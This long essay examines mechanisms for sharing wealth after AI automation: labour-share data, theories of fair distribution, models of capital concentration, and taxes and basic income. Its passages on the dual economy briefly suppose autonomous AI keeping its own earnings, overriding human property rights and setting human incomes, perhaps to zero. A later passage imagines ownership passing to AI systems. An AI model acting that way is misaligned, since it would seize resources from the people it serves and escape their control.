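# Sharing resources fairly after the singularity: the mechanisms proposed and whether institutions can secure them

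## What there would be to share, and what could count as fair

The technological singularity is a hypothetical period in which artificial intelligence (AI) improves itself, and the economy with it, so fast that ordinary forecasting fails. The shift to an economy that runs mostly on machines is the part that matters for the distribution of wealth. Most households now live on wages, or on pensions and benefits that other people's wages pay for. If machines did nearly all productive work, people would earn little from wages, and the proceeds would go to whoever owned the machines, the land and any newly accessible resources. Economists, philosophers and AI researchers have proposed taxes, public funds, gifts of capital, company pledges and property rules for space to spread those proceeds. Judging these proposals requires some idea of what there is to divide and what would make a division fair.

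Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do the full range of work that people do, though papers use the term differently. *Controlling the capital after AGI* (Trammell and Ho, 2026) includes full robotics in it. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka, 2026) uses it for AI that matches people across a wide range of cognitive tasks, and cites work arguing that current models already qualify. The threshold that matters in that paper's economics is a later one, transformative AI, with which unaided machines could do every economically valuable task better than people, so that firms could replace human labour entirely. Superintelligence is AI far better than the best humans in every field.

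### Who earns and who owns now

Economists divide a country's income, roughly, between workers and owners. The labour share is the part that goes to workers as wages and benefits. The rest, made up of profits, dividends, rents and interest, goes to capital, a term used by most economists and by Axios in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low* (2026). Capital also means everything apart from human labour that helps to produce goods and services. The economist Philip Trammell, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, gives the chair and scissors in a barber's shop as an example. Data centres, robots and land are also capital.

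Employee pay made up 49.6% of US gross domestic income in the third quarter of 2026, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). According to the article, 2026 is on course to be the first year below half since records began in 1929, but the share was also below half in 1929 itself, at 49.5%, in the official yearly series that the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis publishes as FRED's *Shares of gross domestic income*. In that series, the share peaked at 58.4% in 1970 and was 51.9% in 2024. A second official measure is also at a record low, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026* (2026).

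These numbers do not show that machines are already displacing workers. The headline of *Workers’ share of America’s income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) places the low "before the AI boom even begins", and the article cites the economist Gregory Daco, who holds that recent US productivity gains predate AI. Income other than wages also includes more than profit. The national accounts credit homeowners with the rent they would receive if they let their own homes, as the American technology think tank ITIF points out in *The false panic over workers' declining share of income*. Between early 2015 and early 2026, wages and salaries rose 68% while rental income rose 92%, which ITIF blames on too little house-building. Pay can also rise while labour's share falls, as long as other incomes rise faster.

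Inequality can be measured in income, which is what people receive over a year, or in wealth, which is what they own at a given moment. According to Federal Reserve (2026) figures, the highest-earning fifth of US households received 52% of all income in 2024 and the lowest-earning fifth received 3%. The Gini coefficient, the usual summary measure of inequality, runs from 0, where everyone has the same amount, to 1, where one person has everything. Trammell puts it at 0.42 for US income before redistribution and 0.75 for US wealth. About a quarter of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own.

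Shares in public companies are even more concentrated than wealth, with a Gini coefficient that Trammell estimates at well over 0.9. Nobody seems to have measured this directly, so Trammell calculates it from the holdings of four groups: the wealthiest 1% of households own 54% of the stock, the next 9% own 39%, the next 40% own 6%, and the bottom half own 1%. If everyone within each group owned the same amount, the coefficient would be 0.9, but holdings within the top 1% are surely far from equal, which would push it higher. The wealth figure also deserves some caution, since Trammell first published 0.83 and lowered it after the report behind that number went offline.

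Growiec and colleagues explain the gap between the income and wealth figures. Each person has only one brain and must do the work themselves, which limits how much earning power can differ between people. Capital, by contrast, can accumulate without limit and pass to heirs. Wages hold inequality down as long as they make up a large part of income, but they would stop doing so if capital's share of income rose towards 100%.

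### Income, capital and things nobody owns

"Sharing the wealth" can mean sharing yearly income, the capital that produces it, or resources that nobody owns yet. A tax that funds cash transfers redistributes income but leaves ownership unchanged, so somebody has to collect the tax and pay out the money again every year. A transfer of capital changes who receives the income from then on. Sharing unowned resources doesn't, in principle, require any present owner to give anything up.

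Most of those resources are in space. *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI* (Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn, 2020) cites an estimate that self-replicating probes could reach 10<sup>18</sup> to 10<sup>20</sup> stars, or millions of galaxies' worth, if they travelled at a meaningful fraction of the speed of light and no other civilisation were in the way. The paper estimates that these stars could support roughly 10<sup>35</sup> human lives. Nearly all of these resources would become usable only in the remote future, so a share in them wouldn't meet anyone's needs today, but rules that people set early could decide who ends up with them.

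Three instruments recur in the proposals, and Trammell and Ho define them roughly as follows. A universal basic income (UBI) is a regular, unconditional cash payment from the government to everyone. A sovereign wealth fund holds assets owned by the state, which either pays out the returns, as Alaska does, or spends them on public services, as Norway does. Universal basic capital (UBC) gives every person income-producing assets in their own name, such as shares in an index fund, so they can live on the dividends.

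### Standards of fairness

People who defend these instruments all call them fair, and they do not all mean the same thing.

The least demanding standard is that everyone has enough. The philosopher Harry Frankfurt argued in 1987 that this is what matters morally, and that gaps above that level are of no concern in themselves. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) turns this into a test for decision rules: a rule passes if every group's expected utility, or expected benefit, is above a threshold. What the standard guarantees then depends on where the threshold is set and whether it moves as the economy grows.

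John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971) gives priority to the worst off. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) summarises his two principles as equal basic liberties and the difference principle, which permits inequalities only where they bring the greatest benefit to the least advantaged. Under the corresponding test, maximin, a rule passes if no other available rule would leave the worst-off group better off. Derek Parfit later described a milder view, on which a gain counts for more the worse off its recipient is, but a large enough gain to someone richer can still outweigh a gain to someone poorer.

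It is unclear whether Rawls's principles apply to an automated economy, because he worked them out for people who cooperate in producing what they divide. An owner whose machines need nobody's labour might argue that there is no cooperation left to reward. The best answer is probably that the owner still relies on other people's restraint, public order and centuries of accumulated knowledge, though this is a weaker form of cooperation than working.

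Left-libertarians base fair shares on property rights. In *An Essay on Rights* (1994), Hillel Steiner argued that people own themselves and what they make, but that everyone has an equal claim to the value of land, minerals and sunlight because nobody made them. Anyone who takes more than an equal share owes the others the difference. This is the most directly relevant standard for resources in space. It would redistribute much less on Earth at present, because natural resources earn no more than about 5% of income by Trammell's estimate. That estimate excludes city land, whose value comes mainly from the people nearby. Trammell expects the share to approach 100% if solar panels and robot factories ever fill the world, but thinks it may stay low for a long time.

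Other views of fairness would correct for luck. In 1981, Ronald Dworkin distinguished the results of gambles that people choose to take from the results of luck they could not avoid, such as being born with a disability. He held that justice requires compensation for the second kind. Owning the right shares when full automation arrives looks like a mixture of the two, because some holders will have deliberately taken a risk and others will have inherited their shares.

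Reward for contribution is the standard closest to how people ordinarily defend wages and profits. In 1899 John Bates Clark put it in economic terms, arguing that competition pays each worker and each unit of capital what it adds to output. By that reasoning, nearly everything would go to the owners of capital under full automation. Critics have long objected that a machine's contribution is not its owner's contribution, and the objection is harder to dismiss when the owner does no work. The standard can also support claims by the taxpayers who funded the underlying research or the writers whose text trained the models.

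An invented example shows how much the fairest outcome depends on which of these standards is used. In an economy of three people, Anna owns nearly all the machines, while Boris and Clara own almost nothing and have no paid work. The figures are yearly incomes in thousands of dollars. Total output falls as taxes rise because Anna is assumed to invest less.

| Rule | Anna | Boris | Clara | Total |
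|---|---|---|---|---|
| No sharing | 980 | 15 | 5 | 1,000 |
| Top-up to a floor of 40 | 920 | 40 | 40 | 1,000 |
| High tax, equal payments to Boris and Clara | 400 | 250 | 250 | 900 |
| Equal incomes | 200 | 200 | 200 | 600 |

If 40 is enough to live on decently, the top-up meets the sufficiency standard, but it leaves incomes very unequal. Anna keeps 92% of all income, and the Gini coefficient falls only from 0.65 to 0.59, where the highest possible value for three people is 0.67. Maximin favours the high tax because it gives the poorest person 250, the most under any of the four rules. A strict egalitarian would choose equal incomes, even though all three people would be poorer than under the high tax. Few egalitarians are that strict, and those who are would still have to say whether income, welfare or something else should be equal. Under Steiner's standard, if 5% of the original output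 came from natural resources and Anna had been collecting all of it, dividing that 5% equally would give each person about 17. Boris would then have 32 and Clara 22, both below the floor.

Growth widens the gap between a fixed floor and an equal share. If output rose a hundredfold and the floor stayed at 40, Anna would have 99,920 and the rule would still be satisfied.

### Criteria that do not depend on one philosophy

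Some authors try to avoid these disagreements. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom proposed a common good principle, under which people should develop superintelligence only for the benefit of all humanity. Cullen O'Keefe used the principle as the starting point for a proposed company pledge in a 2019 talk. He conceded that distributing the gains "optimally" raises deep questions of moral and political philosophy, and left them open. The principle excludes very little. Compared with no sharing, all three sharing rules in the table benefit everyone except Anna, who stays comfortable under each.

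Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn ask how the special circumstances of superintelligence should change the view of justice a person already holds, without defending any one theory. They arrive at criteria they call universal benefit, epsilon-magnanimity and continuity.

The argument for universal benefit is that building superintelligence may endanger everyone, including people who never agreed to it. Bostrom and colleagues imagine a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but bears her share of the danger. Fairness then requires that she also receive some share of the gains if things go well. This argument gives every living person a claim without appealing to charity or equality. However, it does not determine the size of the claim, and it implies that a safer project would owe people less.

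Epsilon-magnanimity (epsilon is the mathematical symbol for a tiny quantity) depends on abundance. Bostrom and colleagues suppose an economy so large that 5% of world output would give every person $40,000 a year, plus excellent healthcare and other goods. At 2018 population levels, that would take a world economy of about $6 quadrillion, 50 to 75 times its 2017 size. The difference between a rich state giving away 0.1% of its output and giving 10% would then matter less than the difference between 0.1% and nothing, so the priority is to make sure that at least a little is given. Almost anyone can accept this because it costs the winners almost nothing, but for the same reason it secures only a minimum for everyone else, and one person could still own 99.9% of everything.

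Continuity is meant to limit that. Bostrom and colleagues distinguish concentration, in which wealth and influence become more unequal, from permutation, in which the ranking of rich and poor changes. They want to avoid unnecessarily large amounts of either. People who care about equality will welcome the limit on concentration but may be less keen on the limit on permutation, which protects those who are rich today. Bostrom and colleagues concede that, disruption aside, people who start out badly off would gain in expectation from a purely random exchange of positions. But they add that people who favour redistribution for unselfish reasons would normally rather narrow the gaps than have a few of the poor trade places with the rich.

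The same paper also argues from self-interest. Nobody yet knows for certain who will build superintelligence, and an extra dollar matters less to people the richer they are. Most parties would therefore benefit from agreeing beforehand that the winner will share, much as homeowners benefit from insurance. Bostrom and colleagues present this as a real-life extension of Rawls's veil of ignorance, the thought experiment in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. They extend the argument to power, since most people would rather have certain control over their own life than a one-in-ten chance of controlling ten lives. The argument weakens as the likely winners become easier to identify, because a company or country that expects to win has less reason to agree to share.

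### Who has a claim

All of these standards divide something among a group, and the choice of group can matter more than the choice of standard.

National taxes and funds favour the citizens of whichever countries can tax the leading companies. There is a case for this, because those citizens paid for the schools, research and courts that the companies used, and Rawls did not extend the difference principle across borders. O'Keefe objects that governments spend tax money mainly on their own voters, which is hard to reconcile with the common good principle. The risk argument also counts against sharing only within a country, because people in other countries face the danger too.

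It is harder to decide what share future people should get. Bostrom and colleagues grant universal benefit to everyone who is alive at the transition or whom it could harm, but it is unclear how much that gives someone born a century later. If people now living divided the reachable stars among themselves, everyone later would have only what earlier generations chose to pass on. Equal shares for all 10<sup>35</sup> lives those stars could support would leave the eight billion people now living with only a negligible fraction of the total.

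Paying every person an equal amount works only while nobody can produce new persons at will. Digital minds, which run on computers and might include copies of particular people, could make that possible. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of child support. States can promise to provide for any child whose parents fail to, because parents have few children, but they couldn't keep that promise if a parent could make a million overnight. One remedy they mention is to require anyone who creates a mind to first set aside enough money to give it a decent life. For voting, they consider splitting the original's vote between the original and the copy, so that each "clan" keeps the same total voting weight. A fund could split dividends the same way, but a copy, who had no say in being made, would then start out with half a share or even a thousandth of one.

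AI systems might have claims of their own. Proposals for redistribution nearly always treat them as capital, which is right if they have no experiences or interests. Bostrom and colleagues think that some future systems could have moral status, and that policymakers could easily overlook it because such minds may be hidden inside a processor and unable to show distress in ways that move people. They also think it may be possible to design a system with human-level intelligence that has no interest in avoiding what would be exploitation for a human. Growiec and colleagues count income that an autonomous AI keeps for itself as lost to a country's inhabitants, just like income paid to foreign owners. Whether the AI is owed that income depends on what kind of mind it has, which economics cannot determine.

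Most of the proposals explicitly assume that humanity survives and that AI is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what the people or institutions it serves intend. O'Keefe's proposal assumes a world that has avoided the worst risks, and Growiec and colleagues limit their main conclusion to "human-aligned" AI. Alignment in this sense does not settle who gets what. Anna's machines could be perfectly aligned with Anna, and Boris and Clara would still be living on 15 and 5. The proposals also tend to take for granted that courts and property titles would still bind whoever commands the machines.

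## How income and wealth would be distributed without new policy

If courts still enforce property rights against everyone, and governments leave taxes and benefits roughly as they are, people's incomes in a mostly automated economy would depend mainly on what they own. How unequal incomes would be depends on how much of all income goes to capital and whether capital becomes more concentrated as it grows, and economists disagree about both.

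### Why capital's share could approach 100%

Until now, production has mostly required both machines and workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so if owners accumulate hammers faster than the workforce grows, each hammer earns less and each worker earns more. Economists call two inputs gross complements if an input's share of income falls as it becomes more plentiful, and gross substitutes if its share rises. Capital and labour seem to have been gross complements. Trammell, who wrote *Capital in the 22nd Century* with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, cites a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies that strongly supports this, at least for the United States. Complementarity would also explain why capital's share of income in developed countries has historically stayed between 20% and 40% even though the capital stock has grown enormously.

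Full automation would remove this brake. Robots that can do everything workers do would be productive without them, so additional robots would stay useful and no longer make labour scarcer. The number of robots could then grow while the number of workers stayed about the same, and a growing share of total income would go to the robots' owners.

Growiec and colleagues put this into a small model. Output comes from physical capital, which includes computers and robots, and from cognitive work, which is whatever tells the machines what to do. People and AI software can both supply the cognitive work:

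Y = F(K, S), where S = G(H, AI)

Here Y is output, K is physical capital and S is all cognitive work, made up of a human part (H) and a software part (AI). K and S are always complements, since machines and instructions produce nothing without each other. But the way H and AI combine changes as AI improves.

How income is divided between people and AI depends heavily on whether their work is complementary or substitutable. In a hypothetical case, people and AI start with equal amounts of cognitive work, in the model's units, and earn equal amounts from it. The quantity of AI work then grows a hundredfold while the quantity of human work stays the same. AI's share of the income falls from 50% to 1% if the two are complements (with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5), but rises to 91% if they are substitutes (with an elasticity of 2).

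While AI is only a tool, the supply of people limits how much it can add. The share of income going to AI software grows at first, then falls back towards zero as the software becomes plentiful. The rest goes to labour and physical capital. Inequality rises for a while because few people own AI, then declines towards its earlier level. Ordinary workers might do well in this phase. In *Will Artificial Intelligence Broadly Raise Living Standards*, Federal Reserve governor Michael Barr (2026) raises the possibility that AI will make workers more productive, with those on lower and middle incomes gaining the most.

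If AI can do some essential tasks alone but not others, people move into the ones it can't. Those tasks limit total output, so a growing part of spending goes to them, which economists call Baumol's cost disease. The long-run shares are the same as with tools, but output rises much more along the way and the period of high inequality may last longer.

Transformative AI changes the outcome because no essential task needs a person any more. Labour's share of income falls towards zero. Software's share may rise sharply at first, by an amount that depends on how much of the existing machinery AI can operate. But the owners of AI software do not keep the proceeds for long, because software is easy to copy and spreads until it has filled all the available computers and robots. From then on, the scarce resource is physical capital.

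| Scenario | Labour's share | AI software's share | Physical capital's share | Inequality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI as a tool | Stays well above zero | Rises, then falls towards zero | Settles below 100% | Rises, then returns to about its old level |
| Some essential tasks automated | Stays well above zero | Rises for longer, then falls towards zero | Settles below 100% | Rises for longer, then returns to about its old level |
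| All essential tasks automated | Falls towards zero | May soar, then falls towards zero | Rises towards 100% | Rises, may overshoot, and stays high |

The last row's result, that physical capital's share approaches 100%, follows from the model's equations only if cognitive work keeps growing faster than physical capital. Growiec and colleagues also assume that the two grow at the same rate in the long run, in which case hardware and software would each keep a steady share. The difference would hardly matter to wage earners, whose share vanishes either way, but it would affect which taxes keep raising money.

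Wages can rise even if labor's share of income falls toward zero. Trammell, in *Is labor a luxury in the long run?*, compares workers among robots to Italians in the world economy. Italians earn a small share of the world's income, but they are richer than they would be if they were the only people on Earth. The simplest models therefore predict that wages will rise after full automation, though Trammell thinks they could also fall to zero.

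All three scenarios assume that people own the AI. Growiec and colleagues also describe a dual economy in which autonomous AI keeps its own earnings, buys its own machines and respects human property. The human economy would become a negligible part of the whole. Inequality among humans might fall, because they would be left with a slow-growing economy that still ran on their own work, but this would be little consolation. In the worst case, AI disregards property rights and can set human incomes at any level, including zero.

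### What labour's share has done so far

Labour's share of income in the US nonfarm business sector fell from 66.2% in late 1960 to 53.7% in early 2026, according to figures Axios published. The share has mostly been between 54% and 57% since 2010, so most of the decline came before generative AI. EconoTimes' *US labor share of national income falls to record low* (2026) reports a later speech in which Barr dated the start of the fall to 2001, after decades in which the share stayed between 60% and 65%.

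Economists dispute how far labour's share of income has fallen. In a June 2026 interview with Patel, the economists Alex Imas and Philip Trammell discussed a paper by Atkinson that finds no decline if the accounting rules are held constant. They also discussed measuring the shares across a product's whole supply chain, which includes the people who made the machines used to produce it. On that basis, capital's share in computers and electronics has been stable at around 50%. So far, every industry seems to need human labour somewhere in its supply chain.

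A further drop in labour's share of income over the next few years would also be weak evidence about whether full automation will follow, because AI software takes a larger share at first in all three of the model's scenarios.

### From a higher capital share to higher inequality

Since wealth is more unequal than earning power, inequality rises with capital's share. Growiec and colleagues measure it by the variance of logarithms, which stays the same if everyone becomes richer in the same proportion. If s is capital's share, labour gets the rest, and owning capital is unrelated to earning power, their formula becomes:

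inequality = s² × (variance of log capital) + (1 − s)² × (variance of log labour)

If the variance of the logarithm is, for example, 4 for capital and 0.25 for labour, someone one standard deviation above the middle has about 7.4 times the typical amount of capital but only about 1.6 times the typical earning power. The last column converts the result into a Gini coefficient, assuming the logarithms follow a bell curve.

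| Capital's share | Part due to capital | Part due to labour | Inequality | Gini coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.09 | 0.73 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 1.96 | 0.02 | 1.98 | 0.68 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 4.00 | 0.84 |

The numbers are invented, but the Gini coefficients for 40% and 100% are close to the US figures of 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. People with more capital tend to earn more. A correlation of 0.5 between capital and earnings would raise the first inequality figure from 0.73 to 0.97 and leave the last one at 4, so inequality would increase somewhat less than the table suggests.

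A more awkward limit is that the formula cannot include people who own no capital, because zero has no logarithm. Growiec and colleagues' second formula, for disposable incomes, avoids this problem and gives a result in the same direction.

Everything in the table comes from the change in capital's share. Growiec and colleagues assume that without new policy capital stays as concentrated as it is now. Trammell and Patel think it would become more concentrated.

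### Frozen shares and widening ones

The French economist Thomas Piketty argued in *Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2013) that inequality tends to grow without limit unless shocks such as wars interrupt it, because the rich save more and earn better returns. He cited American university endowments, the largest of which earned the highest returns between 1980 and 2010. Trammell and Patel think he was wrong about the past, because when the rich accumulated capital, they drove down their own returns and pushed up wages. They expect this correction to fail under full automation, and Piketty to be right from then on.

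Trammell and Patel first suppose that everyone holds their wealth in one index fund that owns all the world's capital. The US Gini coefficient for income would then rise to the Gini for wealth as capital's share of income approached 100%. But the poorest half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, mostly their own homes, and ordinary houses don't help build or run robots. Company shares would gain much more value, and 42% of Americans had none in 2022. Trammell and Patel therefore suggest an income Gini of perhaps 0.95. The highest ever recorded for a country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014.

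Inequality would stabilise if everyone faced the same tax rate, suffered no shocks to their wealth, saved the same proportion of income and earned the same return. L Rudolf L's essay *Capital, AGI, and Human Ambition* describes roughly this outcome, and Astral Codex Ten's *It's Still Easier To Imagine The End Of The World* summarises it. In that summary, AI takes over all labour, including the work of entrepreneurs, so nobody can rise by taking a job or founding a company. Everyone has about equally good AI investment advisers and earns about the same return. All fortunes then grow at the same rate, and people keep the places in the wealth ranking that they held when the transition began.

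L Rudolf L argues that talent is currently hard to buy. Exceptional people are rare and hard to recognise, and many care more about their own project than about the highest bidder. This gives people without capital a way to advance. For an investor, an AI worker has none of these drawbacks, because anyone who can pay for the computers can run another copy. A venture fund could launch hundreds of AI-run companies without looking for founders. L Rudolf L thinks politics might be among the careers least affected, since voters probably want human politicians.

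If each family's share of wealth stayed fixed, nearly everyone who owned something at the start could still become richer. A family with a millionth of a country's capital would keep its millionth of a much larger total. Growth in asset values, however fast, would not benefit families that owned nothing.

Shares of wealth stay fixed only if people save at the same rate, and at high returns small differences in saving have large effects. Suppose two households start with the same wealth and have no income except a 20% annual return on it. One saves 90% of its income, so its wealth grows by 18% a year. The other saves 50%, so its wealth grows by 10%. After fifty years, the first household's wealth has grown about 3,900-fold and the second's 117-fold, which makes the first about 33 times as rich. At a 5% return, the same saving rates would make it only 2.6 times as rich.

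By the same arithmetic, a household with a tenth of its neighbour's wealth could overtake the neighbour in about 33 years if it saved 90% and the neighbour saved 50%. Few poor households could do this, because a 20% return on $50,000 of capital is $10,000 a year, and saving 90% of that leaves $1,000 to live on. Trammell and Patel note that the rich have in fact tended to save more, but their argument requires only that some people persistently save more than others, for whatever reason. Those people would grow steadily richer relative to everyone else.

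Wealthy investors may also earn higher returns than small savers. Much of each year's growth comes from small, new companies that expand very quickly, and only founders, early employees and large investors can buy in while they are private. Private firms held 8% of US corporate capital in 2000 and hold 19% now. Trammell and Patel attribute this mainly to intangible assets such as proprietary technology, which outsiders struggle to value and which can lose value if the firm explains them. Large investors can afford to investigate such firms, but small savers cannot. If wealth became concentrated enough, companies would also have less reason to list their shares, because the public would have little money to invest. The trend could reverse if AI made intangible assets easy to value or small savings easy to pool. Trammell and Patel consider either outcome possible, but they doubt that the gap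 in returns will close completely.

Heirs have often spent the fortunes they inherited. Family trusts already make this harder, and Trammell and Patel expect richer families to use more of them, perhaps with AI trustees that reliably follow their instructions. Today the children of someone who loses everything can still work, but without wages, neither they nor their parent would have much chance of recovering.

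### Land, obsolescence and the limits to accumulation

Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, accepts that AI may raise capital's share of income but disputes the inference that it would reach 100%. Labour's share would reach zero if machines were perfect substitutes for people, so that people had no comparative advantage in producing anything. Otherwise, it would reach zero only if capital grew without limit relative to labour, a possibility Albrecht examines more closely.

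People add to the stock of capital only while it earns enough to cover depreciation and reward them for waiting. Depreciation includes obsolescence, and the rapid progress that makes AI a good substitute for workers also makes last year's chips obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value each year and savers want 3% on top, new capital has to earn 33% a year, and accumulation continues only if it still earns that much as the stock grows. If land, energy or anything else eventually runs short, returns fall below that level and accumulation stops. Capital's share of income might then settle at 60% or 70%.

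Whether returns could stay so high depends largely on how fast automated industry can reproduce itself. If robots and factories could build a complete copy of themselves in a year, the return before depreciation would be around 100%, far above Albrecht's threshold. If it took five years, the return would be about 20%, which is too low. Nobody has built such an industry, so both figures are guesses.

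Albrecht is probably right that economists have treated the extreme case as more certain than it is. But inequality could rise sharply even without the extreme case. A capital share of 70% gives 1.98 in the table above, nearly three times the figure for 40%. Scarce land could limit what robot owners earn, but this would not help workers much because the rent goes to whoever owns the land.

### Work that people want other people to do

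A different objection is that some human work will stay scarce because customers want a human to do it. In *What will be scarce?*, Imas, director of AGI economics at Google DeepMind, calls this work the relational sector. It includes nursing, teaching, therapy, childcare and hospitality, as well as art and live performance. Imas's first example is Starbucks. Making coffee is easy to automate, and the company tried running its shops with fewer people and more machines, but it decided this was a mistake and began hiring more baristas per shop.

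The historical model is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% now. Food became cheap, but people could eat only so much, so they spent the money they saved on other things. Imas cites research by Comin, Lashkari and Mestieri, who attribute over 75% of such shifts between sectors to people becoming richer and wanting different things, and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. Richer households already spend a larger share of their money on relational goods. The top fifth of US households spend 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the ratio is much higher for restaurant meals, entertainment and education. In an experiment by Imas and Graelin Mandel, people bid 44% more for a human-made art print when it was the only copy, compared with 21% more for an AI-generated one.

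Trammell agrees that the mechanism could work, and shows how with a simple measure of a consumer's satisfaction:

u = 10(1 − e<sup>−K</sup>) + (1 − e<sup>−L</sup>)

K is the quantity of machine-made goods and L the quantity of human services. Machine-made goods can give the consumer up to 10 units of satisfaction and human services only 1, so the consumer has no strong preference for human services. If L stays at 1 and prices reflect what one more unit of each is worth to the consumer, labour receives about 9% of spending when K is 1, 52% when K is 5 and 99% when K is 10. When K is 10, the consumer has so many machine-made goods that another one is worth almost nothing.

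Trammell expects labour's share of income to fall towards zero, mainly because machines will keep making new kinds of goods for people to buy. An economist in Mongolia in the year 1000 could have predicted that people would soon have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers, but people later invented cars and smartphones. Going to a human concert also takes time that could be spent on something better. And some very rich people may prefer to compete over the size of their fortunes rather than spend them on other people's services. Arts, entertainment and recreation make up 1.1% of US GDP, and wages in that sector make up less than 0.6%.

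Imas replies that performers are the wrong comparison, because relational work is much broader and its main sectors employ nearly 50 million Americans. That is fair, but many of those people may have their jobs only because no machine can do them yet. Finding out would require asking customers how much extra they would pay for a human if a machine could do the job equally well. Imas told Patel that nobody has collected such data, so the size of the relational sector after full automation is still unknown.

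Imas claims only that labour's share won't fall to zero, and it may well fall. If it stopped at 20%, the variance formula would still put inequality at 2.57, compared with 0.73 at today's more balanced shares. Patel argued in the interview that money would also leave the human economy, because people who work in human services spend some of their wages on machine-made goods, but machines don't buy coffee from baristas. The money would return mainly when people who own machines spent it on human services, so their tastes would determine how many others could earn a living.

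### New bottlenecks and new owners

Some of L Rudolf L's critics think the main mistake in the frozen-ranks argument is that it treats all capital as alike. They argue that once labour is no longer scarce, value should move to whatever is scarce next, such as chip factories, electricity or rare earths. The owners of those assets would grow richer relative to the owners of shops and office blocks, and some of today's rich would fall in the ranking. Nvidia has already become one of the world's most valuable companies by selling scarce chips.

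L Rudolf L answered that chip factories and power stations are capital too. Such a reshuffle changes which owners are ahead, but people who own none of these assets gain nothing. It still weakens the assumption that everyone will earn the same return, and it makes owning a single asset, such as a house, riskier than owning a little of everything.

A reader who commented on Trammell and Patel's essay went further, arguing that fast technological change keeps creating new forms of capital, whose value AI systems would understand sooner than people could. Today's rich might then lose ground along with everyone else as ownership passed to the AI systems. Even if no one broke property law, that would lead to the dual economy that Growiec and colleagues describe.

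## Taxing capital and AI, and paying everyone in cash

The most widely discussed remedy for such an unequal economy is to tax the owners and pay everyone a universal basic income. The tax and the payment form one mechanism, although people often argue about them separately. A household that receives $20,000 and pays $5,000 towards the scheme is $15,000 better off.

Suppose that all income comes from capital, and that the government taxes it at 30% and shares the revenue equally. If x is a person's income before the tax, in multiples of the mean, that person ends up with:

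0.7x + 0.3

Someone who owns nothing receives 30% of mean income. An owner with 100 times the mean income keeps 70 times the mean after tax, plus the same payment everyone else receives. Anyone who starts below the mean gains, which is almost the whole population if a few people own nearly everything.

The Gini coefficient also falls by 30%, whatever its starting value. The 0.95 that Trammell and Patel suggest for a fully automated economy would become about 0.67, still above the highest figure on record for any country. Lowering it to 0.42, the US figure before redistribution, would take a tax of about 56%. These figures assume that the tax doesn't shrink the economy, which is what opponents of such taxes mainly dispute.

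The total cost of a basic income can be misleading, because many people fund part of their own payment through taxes. If half the population had 1.5 times the mean income and the other half had 0.5 times, a 30% tax would collect 30% of total income but move only 7.5% of total income from the richer half to the poorer half.

### What the payment does without the tax

Growiec and colleagues argue that a basic income alone does not change inequality, because giving everyone the same amount leaves the variance of incomes unchanged. This is true of absolute gaps. If two people have incomes of 10 and 90 and each receives another 50, they have 60 and 140. The gap is still 80 and the variance still 1,600.

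However, relative inequality falls a great deal. The richer person used to have nine times as much as the poorer one and now has 2.3 times as much, and the Gini coefficient drops from 0.4 to 0.2. Growiec and colleagues' formula divides each income by the mean so that growth alone doesn't count as inequality. By that measure, variance falls from 0.64 to 0.16. Their claim therefore holds for absolute variance but not for the measure they define. They concede that the Gini coefficient would be "slightly affected", which is fair for a small payment but not for one this large.

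The example also creates 100 units of income out of nothing. If the government printed the money and there was nothing more to buy, prices would double, and the two people could buy what 30 and 70 bought before. A 50% tax with equal payments would have the same result. If the government instead charged each person 50 to fund the payment, nobody's position would change on any measure. Growiec and colleagues are therefore right on the practical point that the effect of a basic income depends on who pays for it.

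### Why taxes on wages would not be enough

At present, workers pay for much of what governments do. In their primer on taxation, Korinek and Lockwood (2026), in *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, calculate the most that a tax on wages could raise as labour's share of income falls. In their model, the maximum as a share of output is:

s / (1 + εs)

Here s is labour's share and ε measures how strongly people's working hours respond to take-home pay. If ε is 0.5, the ceiling is 46% of output when labour's share is 60%, and 18% when it is 20%. All US taxes together raise about 25% of GDP. Wage taxes alone could not raise that much once labour's share fell below about 29%, and at a 29% share the tax rate would have to be nearly 90%.

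Revenue from wage taxes need not fall in dollars when labour's share of income falls. In the extreme scenario of *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), labour's share drops from 60% to 45% by 2030, but GDP is about a third higher than it would have been without AI, so total wages hardly change. Tabarrok (2026), in *AI, Redistribution, and the Size of the Pie*, uses this result to argue against equating a lower share with poorer workers. But workers fare very differently in that scenario, with nearly one in five cognitive workers unemployed. And if a wage tax raised the same amount every year, the payment it funded would fall steadily behind other incomes.

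The main alternatives differ in what they tax, how people could avoid them and what they would do to investment.

| Tax base | What the tax falls on | How people could avoid it | Effect on investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital income | Profits, dividends, interest and rent | Disguising profits or investing abroad | Discourages it, especially when returns are high |
| Wealth | The value of assets, even those that pay no income | Undervaluing private companies or moving assets abroad | Discourages it |
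| Compute and robots | AI chips, data centres and robots | Relabelling machines or building them abroad | Discourages these machines in particular |
| Tokens | The output of AI models | Charging less for tokens and more for something else | Small if only final consumers pay |
| Land | The value of sites without their buildings | Disputing the valuation | Almost none |
| Energy | Power used by machines and households | Using less power or moving data centres | Discourages power-hungry equipment |
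| Consumption | Whatever people spend | Postponing purchases, buying abroad or making things at home | Small if the rate stays constant |

### Taxing what people spend

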